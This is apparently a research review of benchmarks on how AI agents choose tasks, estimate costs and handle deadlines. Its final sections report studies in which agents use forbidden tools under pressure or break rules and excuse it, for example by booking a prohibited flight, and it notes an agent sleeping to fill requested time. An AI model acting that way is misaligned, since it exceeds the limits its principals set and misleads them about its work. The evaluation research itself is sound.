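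| Self-knowledge | The agent expects to complete the database migration, which it always fails | Compare its stated chances of success with its results |
| Cost estimation | It expects the crash to take one hour instead of four | Test it only on tasks that it is able to complete |
| Choice | It estimates everything correctly, fixes the export and the search, and wastes the last hour | Check whether its choices follow from its own estimates |

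Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found many failures of self-knowledge and cost estimation. The evidence on choice is more mixed.

### Planning on half the tokens

In TRIAGE, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested how models choose among problems when they don't have enough tokens (the word fragments a model writes) to finish them all. They divided the problems into pools of about 30 and, for each pool, gave each model half the tokens it had used on the whole pool in its recorded first attempts. Before attempting any problems, the model had to list the ones it would try, in order, with a number of tokens for each. Every problem was worth one point, so the point values didn't indicate difficulty.

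The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. The test covered 20 models. Ten of them were tested both with and without extended reasoning, which makes 30 configurations.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta used the recorded attempts to score each plan in two ways. Under advisory scoring, they ignored the model's token numbers and worked down the list, subtracting the tokens recorded for each problem from the budget until the next problem didn't fit. Under binding scoring, they subtracted the number the model had written, and a solved problem earned its point only if that number covered the tokens recorded for it.

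Suppose a model has 5,000 tokens and lists two problems that it can solve, with recorded token usage of 2,000 and 3,000. It allocates 1,000 tokens to the first and 4,000 to the second. Advisory scoring gives it two points, but binding scoring gives it one because the first problem got too few tokens.

On the scale where random order scores 0 and the oracle scores 1, the average was 0.10 under advisory scoring and −0.60 under binding scoring. The plans missed about half of the oracle's points under advisory scoring and 88% under binding scoring.

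The drop from 0.10 to −0.60 mainly measures how much the models lost through their token estimates. The negative score doesn't mean that a random planner would have done better under the binding rule, because Al Nazi and Roy Dipta used the same random reference for both kinds of scoring, and that reference always uses the recorded token counts instead of predicting them.

The average of 0.10 also hides large differences between models. GLM 5.1 without extended reasoning did well on all four collections under advisory scoring:

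| Collection | GLM 5.1, advisory | GLM 5.1, binding |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.76 | −0.71 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.68 | −0.82 |
| Programming | 0.88 | −0.62 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.71 | 0.42 |

These figures come from one plan per pool, and there were only two pools of mathematics problems. Still, GLM 5.1 seems to have chosen fairly well which problems to attempt first, but to have estimated badly how many tokens most of them would take.

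On average, the models left 31% of the problems out of their plans. They had solved about a quarter of these in their recorded attempts, compared with about 40% of the problems they listed and reached before the tokens ran out. So the models probably chose what to omit better than chance, although a limited budget also favours short problems, which tend to be easier.

Another 26% of the problems were on the list but out of reach. The model had therefore meant to do nearly half of the work it left undone, but an evaluator who saw only the finished problems could not have told which of the undone work that was.

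### Were the models wrong about costs?

To find out how much the token estimates mattered, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta changed the allocations in 1,143 of the half-budget plans but kept the chosen problems, their order and the total budget the same.

| Tokens for each chosen problem | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| The model's own allocation | −0.57 |
| An equal share of the budget | −0.13 |
| The recorded cost plus 20% | 0.12 |
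| Advisory scoring of the same plans | 0.21 |

The models would have done better by dividing the budget equally than by using their own estimates. They gave 80% of the problems they chose less than the recorded amount needed, typically about a quarter of it.

Poor self-knowledge can't explain this. Another test of ten configurations used pools containing only problems the model had already solved once. The binding score was still negative in 66 of 71 pools, and 79% of the chosen problems still got too few tokens.

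A single recorded attempt is a noisy reference. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta repeated the attempts, the number of tokens used on a problem typically varied by about 13% of its average, far too little to explain allocations of a quarter of the tokens used. The noise is a bigger problem for the advisory score, which depends on which problems the model happened to solve the first time. In a small trial with new attempts, models beat the oracle, which is meant to be perfect, in three of six pools.

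A more serious objection is that allocating tokens is an unnatural task. The models were told to estimate the tokens required, but not that an estimate even slightly too low would forfeit the point. With that warning, a model would have added a margin. The models also listed about two thirds of the problems on a budget that covered half the tokens needed for the full set, so some of the shortage may come from choosing too many problems rather than from underestimating the tokens they required.

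The binding rule also assumes that a model can't solve a problem more briefly than it did before. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested this by telling three models to solve each problem within the allocation they had chosen for it. Accuracy rose for all three (for GLM 5.1, from 8.8% to 17.1% of the chosen problems), so the recorded usage was not the minimum needed. But GLM 5.1 stayed within its allocation only 16% of the time, and Kimi K2.5 only 6%. The allocations were therefore poor predictions of what the models would use, however one interprets the binding score.

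For an evaluator interested in priorities, the advisory score is more useful. A software team needs an agent to know that one fix takes four times as long as another, but rarely needs it to predict its token use to within a few per cent. The models were only modestly good at such comparisons. In the pools of solved problems, they ranked the one that needed fewer tokens ahead of the other 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random order.

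### Questions that have no answer

Some options are not worth pursuing for any agent. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta added science questions to the pools that could not be answered from the information given, and measured the share of them that each model left out of its plan. This share ranged from 0% to 76% across the 30 configurations. Extended reasoning raised the average from 26% to 47% for the ten models tested with and without it.

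A model can also get a high rate by omitting too many questions overall. Without extended reasoning, Qwen 3.5 35B omitted 76% of the unanswerable questions, but it also omitted many answerable ones. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta subtracted the share of answerable questions omitted from the share of unanswerable ones omitted, and the model scored only 0.20. With extended reasoning, it omitted half as many unanswerable questions but scored 0.36. All ten models scored higher on this measure with extended reasoning, and their average rose from 0.14 to 0.45.

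This is encouraging for models that reason at length, although the test gave them little reason to skip questions. The budget was large enough to attempt the whole pool, so a model lost very little by attempting a hopeless question.

### Nine contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested self-knowledge more directly. They offered models nine programming contracts, one after another. A model earned a dollar for correct code, lost a dollar for incorrect code, and could decline any contract without penalty. Before each decision, it saw the results of earlier contracts and estimated its chance of success.

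Half of the contracts were for tasks the tested models could solve, and half were for tasks they failed. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted exactly those it could complete would earn $4.50 over the nine contracts.

A contract with probability p of success has an expected profit of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so a model whose only goal is to maximise profit should accept whenever p is above 50%. Suppose a model estimates its chance of success at 70% when the true figure is 40%. Accepting is the right decision given that estimate, which implies an expected profit of 40 cents, but the model will lose 20 cents on average.

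Barkan and colleagues found that each model nearly always took on a task when its own stated chance of success was above a certain threshold, and declined it otherwise. The models were somewhat cautious, requiring better than even odds. But every model overestimated its chances, and kept doing so after failing half of the tasks it had seen.

Some models learned to compensate. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 increased their profits most, mainly by declining more often (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms). They got only slightly better at telling which contracts they could complete (their sensitivity).

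The finding that models choose rationally calls for some caution. A model gave its estimate and then its decision in one short reply, with no room to reason, so a reply such as "80%, yes" may only show that the model avoids contradicting itself within a line. The contracts also didn't compete with one another, because declining one freed no time for the next. The experiment therefore shows whether models know when they will fail, but not whether they can compare two tasks when they would complete either one.

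Newer models are still overconfident, though by different amounts. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before taking any action, then had them attempt each task 32 times. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. The two small models, with nine billion parameters each, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated an 88% chance of success on a task that it failed all 32 times.

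Even GLM-5.2's estimates were not very informative. Its Brier score on the easier set was 0.21. It succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts there, so predicting 72.8% for every task would have scored 0.728 × 0.272 ≈ 0.20, which is slightly better. An agent would probably gain little from using such estimates to decide which tasks to skip.

### Paying for better evidence

Once work has started, an agent has to decide whether the next step is worth taking. In EcoAgent-Bench, Wu and colleagues attached a price to every action. A local keyword search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a broad web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260. In 115 of the 304 tasks, the cheap sources lack part of the answer, so the agent has to buy deep research. In 72 others, ordinary search results already contain the answer. Most of the rest require a choice between a cheap model and an expensive one. Ten tasks contain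 a false premise, so the agent should look at the evidence and stop.

The script that always pays for the expensive option passed 76.3% of the tasks overall because of the mix of tasks. It passed all 222 tasks in the groups where an upgrade is sometimes necessary, but only 10 of the 82 (12.2%) in the groups that reward saving.

The script also lost nothing by overspending on 53 of those 222 tasks, where the cheap option would have been enough but the budget covered the expensive one. It had access to the correct answers as well. Its score therefore depends on the mix of tasks and budgets and doesn't measure how well a real agent would answer.

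Three language models that had to find the answers themselves did much worse:

| Model | Groups where an upgrade is sometimes necessary | Groups that reward saving | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% |

Claude Sonnet and Gemini mostly spent too much, going over budget on 74% and 99%, respectively, of the tasks where a cheap search was enough. GPT-5.4 spent the least and never bought deep research on the 115 tasks that required it. It gave up on 45 of those, reporting too little evidence.

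One of its runs shows how an agent can lose an option without ever rejecting it. GPT-5.4 had a budget of 480 units to find out which comics brand a song on a 1977 album mentions. It used 228 on local and web searches, found nothing, and stopped. The web searches had left it with 252 units, eight too few for deep research, which was the only action that would have worked. A run that took a few steps using little of the budget and then did deep research found the answer with 322 units in total.

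Raising the budget didn't fix this. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units on the same 115 tasks, and it bought deep research in none, one and three of them. Gemini responded to a larger budget, but on the wrong tasks. Where cheap evidence was enough, it used deep research in 1.4% of runs at the two lower budgets and 19.4% at the highest.

I̶t is hard to say how much of GPT-5.4's result reflects its judgment.

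It made no tool call at all in 64% to 79% of those runs, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the tools. In a different set-up, where agents worked in a folder of files, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed 46% of the tasks in the upgrade groups. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54% of those tasks and 96% of the tasks in the groups that reward saving. These higher scores are weak evidence of better spending decisions, because the logs from that set-up don't show which priced actions an agent chose, and the files may have contained hints about the right approach.

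### Giving up on a run that will fail

A plan made before any work starts may understate how well an agent chooses if it can revise its plans as it goes. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta let three models change their plans after each problem. Two did better, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from an average of 7.5 points to 6. The trial covered only two pools of mathematics problems per model and compared fresh attempts with recorded ones, so it is weak evidence about whether replanning helps. On average, replanning took three times as many tokens as solving the problems, counting what the models had to reread.

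Feedback helps only if agents draw the right conclusion from it, and they often don't. Barkan and colleagues had ten models fix real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified and re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Their confidence rose quickly on bugs they went on to fix, but it also rose slowly on bugs they failed to fix. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and models with extended reasoning were no better than the others.

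In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with five newer models. They recorded complete runs in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, question answering with a search tool, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed the beginning of each run, stopping at every turn to ask the same model how much more of the budget it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

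In every setting, all five models more often underestimated than overestimated the resources they still needed to finish a task. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. A model's success rate correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with how well it judged feasibility.

Even so, the judgments were good enough to save a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible":

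| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms | Failed runs stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% | 124 of 215 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% | 123 of 221 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% | 101 of 183 |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 4.9% | 140 of 306 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% | 62 of 169 |

A false alarm here is a turn in a successful run where the model called the task impossible. Stopping at the first alarm would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

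Models can produce these savings despite recognising failure so late, probably because one alarm is enough to end a run, even if the model would have changed its mind a turn later. If a model has an independent 20% chance of raising the alarm at each turn, the run will end within five turns 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. A model that misses failure at most turns can therefore still be useful if it rarely raises the alarm on runs that would have succeeded.

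The savings were largest for the warehouse and SWE-bench, and close to zero for question answering, where runs were short. They are hypothetical, because Lin and colleagues calculated them from finished runs. An agent working on its own may not act on a judgment it gives when asked, and most of the agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* did not.

An agent with other work to do should sometimes drop a task before it becomes impossible. Suppose the fix for report 7 still has a 30% chance of helping 40 users but needs two more hours. Continuing would help an expected 0.3 × 40 / 2 = 6 users an hour, so if work on other reports would help 20 an hour, the agent should switch now. BAGEN gives the agent nothing else to work on, so it tests whether an agent can recognise an impossible task, but not whether it can leave a feasible task for a better one.

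### Choosing between research proposals

All of these tests have a correct answer that a computer can check, but the choice of a research direction doesn't. An AI agent that does research will have to turn down far more ideas than it pursues. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

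Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than chance. More reasoning raised its agreement from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

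Claude Opus 5 was among the models that did no better than chance, even though it came out after Fable 5.

Baig and colleagues found two habits that explain some of the errors. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but the habit is plausible for systems trained to follow instructions. It would also affect an agent that has to tell its user that a requested line of work isn't worth pursuing.

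The human standard is less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without filtering for confidence. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with the researchers' judgment, and they may be wrong about which ideas would work.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection seems right, so the result applies only to first impressions. First impressions still matter, because it would be impractical for an agent with a hundred ideas to investigate each one before deciding which to drop.

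### Training agents to predict failure

If poor self-knowledge causes many of the bad choices, training might help. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on examples of box-pushing runs labeled with the correct judgment. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the resources a run still needed was harder. After further training with reinforcement learning, 47% of its predicted ranges contained the true figure, up from 10.5%. Models trained in one setting kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested in another.

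Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the same small model while it was acting in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At every step, the model had to state its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. It attempted each task six times, and after each attempt Hathidara scored every confidence statement against the outcome, in most versions with the Brier rule. The model therefore learned to predict whether the attempt would succeed, not just whether its next move was sensible.

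The usual measure of such predictions is the chance that a step from a successful attempt gets a higher confidence than a step from a failed one, where 0.5 is guessing. Training raised this from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 for the first three steps of an attempt, depending on the version of the reward. Overall, 20% of attempts succeeded. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate was 49% before training and 56% to 66% after. A control version that rewarded only the correct format showed no clear gain. Training didn't make the agent any worse at the chores.

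The model's stated confidence also became much closer to its actual success rate, but much of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. The model usually fails, and its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that the overall measure combines: knowing which tasks are too hard, and knowing which attempts at a given task are going badly. In ALFWorld, the improvement was in recognising hard tasks, and it appeared at the first step, before the model had seen the result of any action. Telling good attempts from bad ones showed no reliable improvement. In TextWorld, a second text game, that ability did improve during the first three steps and then faded.

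An agent needs to recognise hard tasks early to decide which bug reports to skip. It also needs to recognise a bad attempt so that it can abandon a fix halfway through. Evidence that training can teach agents to recognise bad attempts is still limited, and comes from small models in simple text games, with one training run for each version of the reward.

Better predictions also didn't lead to better triage in ALFWorld. Hathidara calculated how often the agent would succeed if it attempted only the half of the tasks it was most confident about early on. The untrained model would have succeeded in 36.2% of those attempts, and the trained versions in 34.9% to 36.2%.

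## What happens to choices when time runs short?

A shortage of time changes which options are worth pursuing, as the stopping rules showed. It also leaves less time to identify them, and research on people has focused on this difficulty.

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, had people choose between gambles using Mouselab's grid of hidden payoffs and probabilities. Some trials had no time limit, and others allowed only 25 or 15 seconds. With 25 seconds, participants mainly sped up, though they also became somewhat more selective about which cells they opened. With 15 seconds, they also shifted from assessing one gamble at a time towards comparing all the gambles on a single feature, such as the payoff for the most likely outcome.

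Switching to a simpler rule can be sensible when time is short. In computer simulations, Payne and his colleagues found that weighing every feature of every option produces good choices if there is time to finish, but bad ones if time runs out halfway. Rules that start with the most important feature do better when time runs out.

The most important feature may depend on how much time is left. Suppose an agent has an hour and compares bug reports only by the number of users affected. It will start a three-hour fix that would help 500 users, pass over a 40-minute fix that would help 60, and finish nothing. With an hour left, it should first compare how long the fixes take.

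In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011), participants had three seconds to choose from 4, 9 or 16 snacks on a screen while eye-tracking recorded what they looked at. They were good at picking the best of the snacks they had looked at, but what they looked at first had little to do with what they liked. They also favoured certain positions on the screen, which biased their choices. When someone didn't choose a favourite snack, it was most likely because they had never looked at it. An evaluator should therefore expect an agent to miss more options under a deadline, and should not count every option it doesn't pursue as declined.

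### Three things called time pressure

In these experiments, participants knew the time limit, the limit was real, and they presumably felt hurried. With a language model, an evaluator can vary each of these conditions separately.

| What the evaluator changes | Example | What a good agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated deadline | The prompt says that one hour remains | Plan for one hour and decline work that won't fit |
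| Real limit on computation | The software stops the agent after an hour | The same, if the agent can find out about the limit; otherwise it has no reason to change |
| Urgent wording | The user writes "please hurry" with four hours left | Change little, unless the wording implies that a late result is worth less |

Most experiments on agents combine at least two of three factors: a time limit, knowledge of how much time is left, and urgent wording. It is therefore often unclear which one caused a change in results. An agent that scores worse under a limit it doesn't know about may have made the same choices it would have made with ample time, but not finished. An agent that changes its choices after urgent wording may not know how much time is left.

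### Can agents keep time?

A stated deadline is of little use to an agent that can't tell how much time has passed. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to automated research. Agents were asked to do each task three times from scratch, working for a different set period each time, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes for a short question. They had access to a clock.

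| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical factor by which the runtime missed the request | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Runs that ended within 5% of the request | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in runtime on the same task when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

With a factor of 2, a ten-minute request would typically end after five minutes or twenty. Fable overran the shortest requested duration for a task 79% of the time and stopped before the longest 89% of the time, so it mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. In one run, it was asked to work for 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, and answered after fifteen. Fable followed the request more closely on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve. Most of the difference between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers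 swapped the software the two models usually ran in.

These requests differed from deadlines because the agents had to work for the full period and nothing stopped them when it ended. The only limit was a hidden cut-off at twice the longest request for that task. An agent that finished a 20-minute request in five minutes disobeyed the instruction but would have met a 20-minute deadline. For a test of priorities, the overruns on short requests are more worrying than early finishes, because an agent that can't cut its work short will miss a real deadline.

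An agent that ends on time also hasn't necessarily used the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined 158 of Astra's runs and found that in 14 it had apparently finished and then issued a command to sleep. In another 74 it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, so sleeping was fairly harmless here. But an agent with a backlog would be wasting time it could spend on another report.

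The researchers also asked the agents to forecast how long each task would take when no period was requested. The forecasts were mostly too high, averaging about three times the actual runtime for Sol, 1.3 times for Fable and 1.4 times for Astra. In TRIAGE and BAGEN, by contrast, models underestimated the tokens they needed, so agents may overestimate time but underestimate tokens. An agent that overestimates time will decline work it could have finished. If Sol expected a 12-minute fix to take 36 minutes, it would reasonably decline the fix with half an hour left, and an evaluator could mistake the forecasting error for a high acceptance threshold.

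### Working against a real limit

*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) set time limits on mathematics and science questions and marked late answers as wrong. The limit was three quarters of the time a model took without one. Five ordinary models finished between 18% and 75% of the questions on time, depending on the model and the collection of questions. Models could check the elapsed time with a tool, but GPT-5.1 used it on only 8% of questions in two of the three collections.

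Some of these successes may have been luck, since runtimes vary and a model that ignored the time limit would sometimes finish within it. The Qwen models' reasoning stayed about the same length whether they had more time or less, which suggests that they mostly ignored the limit.

Ma and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate solutions that met their time limits. They then used reinforcement learning that gave late answers no reward and rewarded correct answers more when they used a larger share of the allowed time. Training raised the proportion of questions finished on time from 30% to 53% on competition mathematics, from 36% to 52% on graduate-level science and from 48% to 56% on a broader mathematics collection. On the broader collection, the imitation stage alone produced the whole improvement. Rewarding a model for using more of its time could also teach it to pad its work, much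 as Astra did by sleeping.

The same study shows that the best agent under a time limit can depend on how quickly the environment responds. In text adventure games where each move got an instant response, a model with 8 billion parameters sometimes beat one with 32 billion because it could make more moves before time ran out. When each response took about 50 seconds, both made similar numbers of moves and the larger model did better. Comparing agents under a time limit therefore partly measures their speed. Giving each agent a limit based on its own usual runtime would make it easier to compare their judgment.

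*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated clock so that differences in hardware don't affect the timing. In its game BombRush, an agent moves across an eight-by-eight grid to find a hidden bomb before it explodes. After each move, the agent learns the bomb's distance and direction and the time left. Reasoning also uses up time. In one example, 500 tokens take five seconds off the clock. The agent therefore has to decide whether more reasoning is worth the time it could spend moving.

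Two of the four models, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, wrote less per move as time ran down, but not in an untimed version of the game where the bomb was replaced by a treasure. Qwen2.5-72B barely changed, but its reasoning was already brief. The fourth model, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, cut its reasoning sharply after the first move in every version of the game, though by more when there was a clock. The shorter reasoning under time pressure resembles the speeding up that Payne and his co-authors saw in people, but it does not by itself show that the models chose better moves or dropped the right considerations.

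A harder version of BombRush comes closer to testing how an agent chooses between options. The bomb moves, and the agent must either use a turn to locate it or advance using old information. It has to judge whether the new information is worth the delay, like an agent deciding whether to open another bug report.

Wang and colleagues also tested urgent wording with no limit on the answer, adding sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to ordinary questions. Six open models shortened their answers by an average of 10.6% on everyday-knowledge questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on graduate-level science. Accuracy on the first two hardly changed. The models respond to tone, but they might also shorten their answers if the user just asked for a brief one.

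### Accepting an offer before time runs out

A negotiation shows more directly whether a deadline lowers an agent's acceptance threshold. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents bargain over job terms such as salary, bonus and start date. The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds and no clock. They knew that each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute. Either side could walk away and take a fixed alternative.

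When two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest were told the time limit only at the start, they reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When every message also stated the number of seconds left, they reached a deal in 32%. The offers were worth almost the same in both conditions, but for offers of equal value under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were 6.4 times higher with the countdown. The countdown therefore made the agents more willing to accept a given offer, as optimal stopping theory recommends when few chances remain.

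The same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds, so it could evidently negotiate under a limit. Counting messages is easier than estimating how long they take to say, but Sehgal and colleagues caution that a message limit also changes the best strategy.

They then replaced the countdown with the words "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" before every message. This produced even more deals than the countdown, both overall and in the longest negotiations. The cue never changed, and it appeared even at the start, when the deadline might be six minutes away. An agent that makes a deal because of it is following an instruction to hurry, not keeping track of the time. An evaluator who put the same words in a backlog prompt might see the agent accept smaller tasks and wrongly conclude that it had planned for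 the deadline.

In later experiments, the researchers tried two other ways to help agents account for time. Each row below compares one of these methods with the other two conditions in the same batch of negotiations, because the model's results drifted over the months.

| Model and added help | Deals with limit stated once | Deals with added help | Deals with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, reminder of the original limit | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
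| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, instruction to estimate the time left | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1, instruction to estimate the time left | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, instruction to estimate the time left | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Reminding GPT-5.1-chat-latest that there was a time limit did little. Asking it to estimate the remaining time worked better than telling it the remaining time, so it apparently had the information it needed but did not use it unprompted. Asking for an estimate helped GPT-4.1 less than a countdown did, and it did not help GPT-5-mini at all. In the main experiment, the countdown made a clear difference in only five of the ten models and settings. Some of the others almost never reached a deal with or without it, so their results are weak evidence of how they respond to time.

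Sehgal and colleagues cite earlier research that found human negotiators concede more as a deadline approaches and that their agreements cluster near the end. They did not test people in their own negotiations, so they have no human figure to compare with the 4%.

### Options that agents normally reject

A lower acceptance threshold is appropriate for a modest job offer or a cosmetic bug, but not for a prohibited action, which is no less harmful when time is short. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep rejecting such actions under pressure.

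The 979 scenarios concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or spread. In each one, the agent has a task and two simulated tools that could complete it. One is permitted, while the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, with a message that the fault lies in the system, not the agent's request, so the agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden tool. The correct response is to keep trying the permitted tool or give up.

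The agent first works without added pressure, then receives up to 12 increasingly forceful messages. Each scenario runs six times, with a different kind of pressure each time. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025), a summary for general readers, lists these as urgent deadlines, financial losses, shortages of computing resources, offers of greater power, threats to shut the agent down, and reduced oversight. On average, the 12 models used the prohibited tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the end of the messages. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest final rate, 10.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 79.0%.

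The agents were aware of the prohibition. When asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, they answered "no" over 99% of the time. But some of their restraint depended on the tool's name. When the researchers gave the prohibited tools harmless-sounding names and left the warnings in place, the average rate of prohibited tool use rose to 64.2%. For o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

The increase from 18.6% to 46.9% does not measure the effect of deadlines. The runs with time pressure ended at 46.4%, in the middle of the range for the six kinds of pressure (42.8% to 49.0%). As the deadline stated in the time-pressure messages moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, the messages also described worse consequences, more urgent demands and closer monitoring, and they came from more senior people. The number of turns the agent actually had did not shrink to match the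 deadline.

The final figure also covers many more opportunities to use the prohibited tool than the baseline. An agent had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 more after each one, or 156 in all, and a single use counted. An agent that gave up still received the next message. The baseline appears to cover only the first 12 turns, since the separate figures for that stage closely match it. If agents that had not yet used the tool had a 3.5% chance of using it after each message, the total would reach 1 − 0.814 × 0.965¹² ≈ 46.9%. Repeated opportunities alone could therefore account for the whole increase.

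The results for individual models suggest that the messages had some effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the prohibited tool in about 4% of scenarios before the first message, then in about another 27% between the first and second. That jump is hard to explain by a few extra turns. But a polite request to continue might have had a similar effect after so many errors, so a neutral message at the same point would be a useful control.

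The deadline is even harder to interpret because the permitted tool had failed permanently. More time would not have helped, so the agent never had to choose between a slow safe method and a fast harmful one. A proposed test could isolate the deadline by giving the agent a permitted tool that works but takes two hours, then setting the time remaining to either one hour or four while keeping the messages, their senders and the number of turns the same. If the agent used the prohibited tool only when one hour remained, it would be responding to the deadline. If it used the tool equally often in both cases, it would have some other reason.

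### Breaking rules to reach the goal

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) argue that agents under pressure give up safety to succeed. They added strict rules to existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and to a medical scenario, then set goals that conflicted with the rules. In one example, a traveller urgently needs to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but the rules forbid flying and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The agent should have explained that the trip was impossible, but it wrote that it had to put the user's arrival first and decided to book a flight as an exception.

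The table gives their results under low pressure, then high pressure. Adherence is the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step. An agent succeeds if it reaches the goal, even by breaking a rule, or if it gives a justified refusal when the task is impossible.

| Model | Rule adherence, low to high pressure | Success, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% to 54.5% | 60.9% to 69.0% |
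| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% to 39.7% | 48.1% to 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% to 46.8% | 66.3% to 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% to 32.8% | 12.2% to 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% to 32.2% | 13.1% to 9.2% |

Adherence fell for all five models, but success rose only for GPT-4o and Llama, and Llama gained just 1.9 points. GPT-4o's results are consistent with trading adherence for success. Gemini lost the most adherence and also succeeded less often, so it either made a bad trade or performed worse under harder conditions.

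Jiang and Tang also claim that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models make excuses for breaking rules. Part of their evidence is that asking GPT-4o to check its own plan increased its loss of adherence only slightly, from 16.6 to 18.0 points. The rest is scores for how far each model rationalised its violations. GPT-4o assigned those scores, and gave its own reasoning the highest score of the five models.

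As in PropensityBench, the pressure combined urgency with goals that the agent sometimes had no permitted way to reach. The agent refused in a version of the Tokyo trip without the urgent wording. This is the right kind of comparison, but it is only one case. A broader test kept urgent messages and tool failures away from the part of the agent that made plans. Adherence still fell by 14.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.5 points for Gemini, compared with 16.6 and 22.4 without this separation. Hiding the pressure helped Gemini considerably, but most of GPT-4o's decline had some other cause.

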